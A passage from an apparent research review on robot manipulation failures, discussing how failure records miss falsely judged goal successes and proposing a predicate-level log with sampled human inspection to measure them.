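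*Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) classifies 63 failures in 800 simulated episodes by visible behaviour, such as choosing a movement that the arm can't make. No class is called a memory failure, even though the tasks test memory. The classes are more reliable because they don't require guessing at causes, but they don't show what the model had inferred about the situation when it chose the wrong action.

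### Failures that never enter the record

A larger omission is attempts that nobody recognises as failures. If a robot wrongly judges that the apple is in the bowl, it stops and its log shows a success. The error enters a failure survey only if a person or an independent sensor later finds the apple elsewhere. If the robot instead fails to detect that the apple is in the bowl, the error may appear as a timeout, an unnecessary retry or a slow run.

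The field records all have this weakness to some degree. Sentry's operators can report only the problems they notice during or after a dive. Seegert and colleagues count human interventions and explain that the software can't detect when it has exceeded its limits. A car may misread a sign or lose track of a parked vehicle without anyone intervening, because the error doesn't affect its route.

Simulated tests find more false successes because the simulator checks the final state, but researchers often count them together with other failures. Albinhassan and colleagues use the class "goal not reached" for attempts that run out of time, repeat the same actions or stop too early. Models that chose their actions directly from images failed this way in 64.2% of VirtualHome attempts. That figure includes an unspecified number of false successes.

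None of these records was designed to count wrongly judged goals, so they can't be used to estimate how often such errors occur. The usual categories don't separate perception errors that affect a precondition, an object's position or the final goal test. Some wrongly judged goals also fall outside the perception category. An investigator might file a failure caused by an ungrounded predicate under software or control.

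### A log that would count misjudged goals

A suitable log would contain an entry for every test of a goal or precondition, whether the robot later succeeded or failed:

| What the program records | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|
| The predicate, the time and the detector's output | Which conditions the robot judged true, and how confidently |
| The source of the stored value: a sensor reading, an issued command or a default | Whether the predicate was ungrounded or false only because no fact was stored |
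| The images and other readings behind the verdict | Whether the evidence supported it |
| The robot's next action | Whether it stopped, continued or tried again |
| The true state, from a person or an independent sensor | Whether the verdict was a false success, a missed success or correct |

The last entry takes a lot of work to obtain outside a simulator, but investigators don't need it for every test. They could take random samples of "true" and "false" verdicts and have somebody inspect the scene before anything changes. The samples must include runs that appear successful, since false successes are found among them. If 300 randomly chosen "true" verdicts contain no errors, investigators can be 95% confident that the actual error rate for "true" verdicts is below 1%.

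The inspector would need a definition of the predicate that doesn't come from the detector's code. Otherwise an apple on top of an upside-down bowl would pass the inspection for the same reason it passed the original test. Asking whether perfect sensors would have prevented each confirmed error could then separate errors caused by noisy detectors from those caused by mislabeled or ungrounded predicates.

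A simulator could produce the same log with little extra work. In MPVI's tests, for example, the simulator already calculated which goal predicates were true at the end of each run. Researchers could compare the system's completion verdicts with the simulator's state throughout the run, then correct one wrong verdict at a time and let the robot continue. The change in the success rate would measure the harm from misjudged conditions, without anyone having to decide whether perception or planning was the main cause.
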